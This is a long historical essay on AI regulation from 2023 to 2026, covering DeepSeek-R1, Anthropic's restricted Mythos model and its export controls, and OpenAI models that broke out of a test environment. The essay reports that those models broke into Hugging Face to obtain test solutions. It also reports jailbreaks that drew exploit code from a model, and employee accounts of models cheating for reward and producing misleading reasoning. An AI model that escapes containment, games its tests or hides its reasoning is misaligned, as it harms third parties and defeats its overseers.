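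No leading laboratory announced a pause. The biologists who called for one in 1974 were leaders in their field and gave up their own experiments, but most signers of the 2023 letter did not run a laboratory that could train such a model. Companies were also competing for customers, and each would have had to trust its rivals to stop too. Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

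### New rules in Europe, China and the United States

When ChatGPT appeared, the European Union was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposed rules depended mostly on what a system was for. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would face strict requirements. This approach did not suit a model with many uses, such as writing poems and computer code. Member states had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but the launch made the question urgent. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of the underlying models.

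France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models late that year, partly to protect European start-ups. Under a compromise negotiators reached in December, most developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for these models began to apply a year later, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

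China regulated faster. Five days before the launch, its regulators had issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which they could build on. They published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final "interim measures" took effect on 15 August. Companies that offer such AI to the public must respect "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The final version was milder than the draft and exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the public in China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, so the measures mainly affected Chinese companies that were racing to build their own versions.

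Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in the US Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but Congress passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and 14 became law, mostly on specific issues such as deepfakes in political advertising. President Joe Biden's administration first obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies. On 30 October 2023, eleven months after the launch, Biden signed an executive order that included a binding rule. The rule, based on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government and share the results of safety tests.

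Biden issued this order without needing Congress, so Donald Trump could revoke it the same way. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### What was surprising about DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. The company belonged to the founder of a Chinese hedge fund and was little known outside the field. R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it largely on maths, programming and other problems with checkable answers, rewarding it for correct ones. OpenAI had shown a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 that November.

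R1 was about as good as o1 on several tests. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American maths competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers could download and run it.

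DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million attracted more attention than any other figure. It came from the company's December 2024 paper on V3, the model it turned into R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. Many people compared the $5.6 million with the total budgets of American companies, which made DeepSeek look more efficient than it was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing decline in training costs.

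Amodei's argument explains R1's price better than it explains why people were surprised. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and many Americans assumed that Chinese companies were well behind. R1 showed that one of them had nearly caught up. OpenAI was already selling a model that could do much the same things, so R1 did not reveal a frightening new ability.

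### The market fall of 27 January 2025

American technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq Composite index fell by about 3%. Investors feared that if good models could be so cheap, AI companies would need fewer expensive chips.

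The cost figure had been public for a month by then, so investors were not reacting to new technical information. Over the previous weekend, DeepSeek's free app had climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart, and its success had become major news. As with ChatGPT, a product that anyone could try drew attention to research that specialists had already read.

Nvidia's shares recovered about 9% the next day. Several executives argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips because people would use it more. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion that July, which suggests that investors had come to agree.

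### Bans on government devices

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks. The bans mostly covered officials' devices, and the usual reason was that the app sent users' data to China.

| Date in 2025 | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | The Garante orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
| 31 January | Texas | Ban on state government devices |
| Early February | Taiwan, Australia | Bans for government agencies or on their devices |
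| February | South Korea | Ministries block access; new downloads of the app stop until April |
| 10 February | New York State | Ban on state government devices |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order ten days after R1's release, compared with four months for ChatGPT. It had dealt with a chatbot before, and DeepSeek had told it that European law did not apply to the company.

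None of these measures limited what AI models could do. They also had little effect on R1, because people could run the published weights on computers outside China. Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January. Researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, used an automated method to get round R1's safeguards and reported that the model failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. This finding was a good argument for safety rules, but it got much less attention in Washington than the race with China.

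### Competition instead of restraint

Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" and said that American companies needed to focus on winning. As after Sputnik, most American politicians wanted their country to move faster. A rule that slowed American companies would have looked like help for the rival that had just embarrassed them. Members of Congress instead proposed restrictions on Chinese AI. One bill would have banned DeepSeek from federal devices, and another would have prohibited importing AI technology from China.

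R1 did not cause the change in American policy, though it made the new policy easier to defend. Trump had revoked Biden's order before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. Before the market fell, he had also appeared with Altman on 21 January to announce Stargate, a project to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, and ordered officials on 23 January to write a plan for keeping American "dominance" in AI.

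OpenAI also responded by competing. Altman praised R1 and said the company would bring forward some releases. On 31 January it launched a cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, and let people try it without paying. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

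## Claude Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, unlike DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, signed his own. Ten days after that, his administration imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

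### A leak, then an announcement

Mythos first became public by mistake, when Anthropic left a draft blog post about it in a publicly searchable data store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported the leak on 26 March, twelve days before the official announcement. The draft described Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had developed and far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. Like the NSA in 2013, Anthropic lost control of the timing, but it kept control of how the model was presented because the leaked document was its own description.

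Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

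Developers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed and the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic had written the document by April. Outsiders could therefore test at least some of the company's claims about a model they were not allowed to use.

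Specialists had some warning that such a model was coming. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high capability" for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released the same week, could find unknown flaws in working software. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had already used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. Mythos was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at attacking software to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Any company that trained a model to program well enough was therefore likely to build something similar.

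### What officials knew

Some of the firms in the project had been using Mythos for several weeks before the official announcement. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with the US government, and RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* quoted a source who said the company had briefed senior US officials before the release.

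About a week before the announcement, Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives to question them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms took part. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, a summary of press reports, describes an April call that also included Elon Musk, so there may have been two calls. TheWrap adds that Vance had championed deregulation until a White House briefing on Mythos made him increasingly concerned.

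Congress was further behind. On 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies had briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff. It called this one of the first briefings lawmakers had received on the subject.

### Warnings to the banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met privately with the heads of some of the largest American banks. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), gives the date as 7 April. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*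 (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which was already one of Anthropic's partners, could not attend.

The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks on 10 April to discuss the same risks. Bloomberg, citing *The Telegraph*, reported that the Bank of England planned to meet with leading bank and insurance executives.

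No government in the earlier cases had reacted to someone else's technology on the day of its reveal. A same-day reaction was possible this time because of advance notice and because financial supervisors already talk to banks about cyberattacks and make them hold capital against such losses. Many of the American executives also happened to be in Washington for an industry meeting. Their meetings with officials produced warnings but no new rules.

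Officials also began to describe the restricted release as partly their own doing. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision and had not mentioned waiting for officials. The company and the government may have wanted the same thing, but no law gave the government a say in the decision.

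### Caution or marketing?

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details once it is fixed. Anthropic did this with individual flaws, and Project Glasswing applied the same approach to the model that found them. The argument for doing so depends on how soon other developers would build a similar model. If they were months away, total secrecy would have wasted time that defenders could use, and a public release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders.

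Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and investors. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that by July the company had submitted paperwork for a stock market listing. The leaked files described a retreat in the English countryside where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

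The same leaked draft contained a better reason for doubt. It described Mythos as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so Anthropic might have held it back for a while even if it had been harmless. Glasswing members would pay $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, more than fifty times what DeepSeek had charged for R1. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because companies often sell expensive models to anyone who will pay.

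The evidence that Mythos was dangerous is stronger than the evidence about Anthropic's motives. Developers of well-known software had repaired real flaws that people had missed for decades. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a consequential breakthrough the day after the announcement. Anthropic was probably both worried about its model and pleased with the publicity.

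### Who got access

Because Anthropic restricted the model's release, a private company decided whose software would be checked first. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

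All eleven launch partners were American. The choice was easier to defend because people all over the world use their products, and a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. A small hospital or water company gains less, since it may run old or specialised software that none of the partners makes, and it may be slow to install repairs. Axios noted that the April briefing for Congress covered the threat to critical services that have few resources.

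Wider access would have helped more defenders but also given intruders more ways in. TheWrap cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor. TheWrap also says the Trump administration asked Anthropic to pause plans to give more organisations access. An organisation left out could therefore be waiting on either Anthropic or the government, and had no formal way to challenge the decision.

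Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. On 6 October 2026, it instead expanded its own scheme for verifying security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into it. Outside security professionals could now apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

### The executive order

Reports emerged in April that the White House, which had earlier opposed testing before release, was considering a formal government review of new AI models (Institute for Family Studies, *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He said he did not like "certain aspects" of the order, and the cancellation reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive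 Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

Trump signed a milder version of the order on 2 June, which cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the AI industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight.

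The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. They were to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models were above it. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the first outside users.

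The order places the 30-day review before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though some accounts describe it simply as a review before release. Had the order applied to Mythos, the review would have taken place before the first Glasswing members received the model. The order sets no separate waiting period before a public release.

This part of the order set no binding rules for developers, and one clause states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Biden's 2023 order had gone further by making its reporting duty compulsory. The firmest duties in Trump's order were for the government itself. Within 30 days, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had to issue binding directives to strengthen civilian government systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order also told officials to help rural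 hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's list of launch partners had left out these kinds of organisation.

### Why the administration acted

Mythos raised a cybersecurity problem, and the administration already regarded cybersecurity as the government's job, so it could act without abandoning its opposition to AI regulation. The order begins with an attack on "overly burdensome regulation" and the previous administration's constraints, then says that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. A warning that a model might produce biased decisions or false information would have been much harder to fit into that argument.

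The people at risk were also influential and easy to identify. No attack using Mythos had happened, but senior officials could name the banks an attack might hit and call their chief executives to a meeting. By contrast, most of the harms people feared after ChatGPT were spread across schools, workplaces and the public.

Officials also had help developing a response. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models, and Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Anthropic says it also worked closely with several departments as they developed the approach in the June order. Policy proposals, which make up Kingdon's "policy stream", usually lag behind a surprise, but these were in development within weeks because Anthropic was helping to supply them.

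The final version disrupted little, which probably mattered most. As with human cloning in 1997, officials could move fast only on measures like that. The administration could agree to ask companies to cooperate, but Trump withdrew a longer review, which might have delayed their products, after the companies complained.

### What voters wanted

Pollsters in these months asked mainly about rules for advanced AI, so their results are little evidence of how many people had heard of Mythos or thought Anthropic was right to withhold it. Support for testing was high in every poll. Two of the polls came from advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (The Hill, *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing*, 2026) and AIPI (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, ran another with YouGov. A Fox News poll came out a week after the abandoned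 signing (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, May | 1,000 Americans | 82% want the White House to vet AI systems for safety; 4% oppose it |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, published 14 May | Republican voters | 71% prefer mandatory testing; 17% prefer voluntary testing |
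| Fox News, published 28 May | Registered voters | 77% call federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent |
| AIPI, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | 65% prefer required review before release; 22% prefer voluntary review |

AIPI polled people just after Trump signed an order that made review voluntary, and most respondents wanted it to be required. Republicans (62%) were only slightly less likely than Democrats (70%) to choose required review. Trump could therefore expect little opposition from his own voters to a stricter order. The resistance that changed the order's text came from industry.

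Some of the wording encouraged support. In one question, AIPI mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before asking about government tests of AI models. The question also included the critics' case, and 59% were in favour of the tests. Answers also depended on the alternatives. A temporary ban on building more powerful AI was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was required safety measures. People clearly wanted some government control, but these polls don't reliably show how much.

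### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5, available to everyone, used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic made them strict so that fewer harmful requests would get past, which meant they also blocked many harmless ones.

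Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models online.

The export-control directive, issued 66 days after the announcement of Mythos, was the first binding rule in the case. Like Italy's order against ChatGPT, it came quickly because it relied on existing legal powers. American export law covers technology that a company shows to a foreigner inside the country, as well as goods it ships abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier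 models. Only ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any intention to license AI models.

The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It said applying the same standard to other companies would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

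Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including one from OpenAI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the company's smallest and cheapest line.

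### How the controls ended

Talks in mid-June failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which relays reporting by *Wired*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with officials had "yielded significant progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait, so the government was now also deciding whose defenders could use the model.

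Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

The withdrawal had conditions. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the first was an agreement by Anthropic to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic's own account lists what it promised the government:

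- earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with time for independent tests before a broad release
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted more harmless programming work. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the protections that its order had treated as inadequate.

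Officials and Anthropic had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. The classified tests in Trump's order were not due until August, and they would measure a model's abilities, while the dispute was about its safeguards. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique.

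### Security or leverage?

The June order came during an existing dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was fighting the designation in court, and in the week of the Mythos announcement an appeals court declined to suspend it. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had also resisted other requests from the administration, including one to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On this reading, officials used a minor technical finding to discipline a company that had repeatedly refused their requests, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares and a fight would hurt it most.

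Officials had reason to worry. According to The Deep Dive, a company had told them that it could get round Fable 5's safeguards and reach abilities like those of Mythos. If that had been true, anyone with an account could have used the abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April. The Amazon researchers were probably not acting out of hostility, because Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models. Acting quickly also made some sense because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could switch it off and later back on.

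The evidence fits a security motive better at the start than after the first few days. Officials could reasonably have acted first and checked afterwards, but the comparison with other models was easy to make, and Fable 5 stayed offline until July. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which stood to gain a lot from showing that the danger was small. The government published no evidence of its own with the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that two other possible influences, an alleged link to China and pressure from competition, remained unclear.

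The known conditions are some evidence against political leverage as the only motive. They concern testing, jailbreaks and research, and none of them required Anthropic to give way on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Most likely, officials were genuinely afraid, on thin evidence, and would have called a company they trusted more before sending it an order. Anthropic agreed to cooperate more closely as part of the settlement, although it had already offered some of this in April, when it said it was ready to help governments assess the risks of AI models.

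## Unreleased AI models come to light, July to November 2026

Anthropic kept Mythos from most users but planned to tell the public about it. Between July and November 2026, people learned of other models they could not use, and no company had planned a launch for any of them. One came to light after a break-in at another company, a second after it helped prove a famous theorem, and others after employees talked to a reporter. Polls that autumn found most Americans uneasy about AI, and President Trump went from calling its dangers a hoax to saying he did not mind guardrails. By early December, the federal government had imposed no new binding rules on AI developers.

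### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

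One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. OpenAI at first called the other "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company described it as an internal-only prototype, which it had since shut down and encrypted (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Unlike a pre-release model, this prototype would never have reached customers, and without the break-in the public would probably not have heard of it. President Trump's June order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, 2026, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*).

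The dates below come from Forlini, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model under test reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; on-call staff let the test continue |
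| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline; OpenAI adds a few details |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and two outside research groups publish their own |

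OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in at first, and seems to have disclosed it soon after finding out. It says it made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day.

The earlier warnings are harder to excuse. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of them, and that the people handling an outage in early July had not understood what another team had seen in May. It also admitted that some of its internal tests lacked the safeguards used on its public products. The company said that if its current monitoring had been running, its security team would have had more than a day's warning before the models reached Hugging Face.

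### Demands for details

AI executives wanted much more information about the incident than OpenAI had given them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but had not given a date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was friendlier. He praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Delangue had an interest in saying this because his business depends on people sharing models openly, but his company's experience during the attack gave him a good argument. Its staff had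 tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to help them respond, but the safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The disclosure led Anthropic and Meta to say within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of the training of its newest models and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's own accident had done more to slow its work than the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

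State officials acted before federal ones. In the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A subpoena legally requires a company to hand over evidence but does not restrict its models. Also in August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause development or face action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026).

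### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The next reveal, on Friday 20 November, harmed nobody. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his personal website. He had made it with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Anthropic itself published no announcement that day (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher claims to have proven Riemann hypothesis using Claude*).

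Alpöge had found the proof late the previous Sunday, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. He asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whether he could announce it, and published the day after the shares began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he calls the timing "horrible" but says, "I just could not live if I waited even longer." If Anthropic had wanted the proof mainly as an advertisement, it would have preferred to publish before the sale, although rules on what firms may say before selling shares may have left it little choice. Members of the public who bought shares on the first day did not know what Anthropic's unreleased model had just done.

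Outsiders could check the proof quickly, even though nobody could yet understand all of it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he published none of them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes what volunteers from the Lean community then tested:

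- whether the formal statement in the code matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it
- whether the code compiles
- whether it proves that statement
- whether it relies on a bug in Lean itself

The proof passed, and the next day the community declared its "full confidence" that it was correct, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). People outside Anthropic could confirm the result without access to the model.

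Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon, even though specialists knew that AI was solving hard problems. OpenAI had announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September, and had released 377 mathematical results in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2035 just before the proof was announced, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters don't update often, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than those dates suggest.

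Mathematicians were astonished. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described "some kind of out-of-body experience". Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement historic but warned that real understanding would take a long time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, saw a danger in the proof. He argued that people had for decades named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous, and that methods that prove theorems should also work on any task with a testable result, including building better AI. He compared the news to a private company's announcement that it had made a huge amount of partly enriched uranium.

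His argument depends on how far the methods carry over, which the proof alone cannot show. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and an expert had guided Claude for months, although Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is excellent evidence of what the model could do, but it does not show whether Anthropic could control it.

### What employees told Axios

Four days later, on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

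The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models were showing less of that reasoning and sometimes producing a misleading version of it.

Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was for the companies to use their strongest models only internally and sell narrower products based on them.

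Neither company denied the main claim in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's July break-in illustrates Anthropic's point, since the prototype did its damage without reaching a customer.

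Two dozen people are a small part of the staff of two large companies, and anonymous sources may be trying to win an argument with their managers, so we can't tell from the word "many" in the report how common the fear was. Outsiders also couldn't test the report's claims, as they could the Lean code. But senior people had said similar things under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads the work of making models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

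Such warnings can also benefit the companies that issue them. Burke, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, suggested that month that the companies wanted to shape how governments would control AI. This suspicion fits executives better than the employees in Mills's report, some of whom accused their executives of losing touch with the risks. Employees who own shares would also lose money if their company could not sell its best models.

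### Polls in the autumn

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), from Our World in Data, cites that result and compares five surveys, finding more negative than positive views in all of them.

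Both polls came after the Hugging Face break-in and before the November reveals, but neither measured what people thought about the break-in. Concern about AI was already high before 2026, and the 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned. As the 1945 polls on the atomic bomb showed, people can see a grave danger without treating it as an urgent political problem. The autumn figures show that a politician who proposed slowing AI down would have had plenty of sympathy, but not how many votes the proposal would have won.

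### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two days later a coalition of campaign groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they complained that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards, with independent audits, and to let states pass stricter laws.

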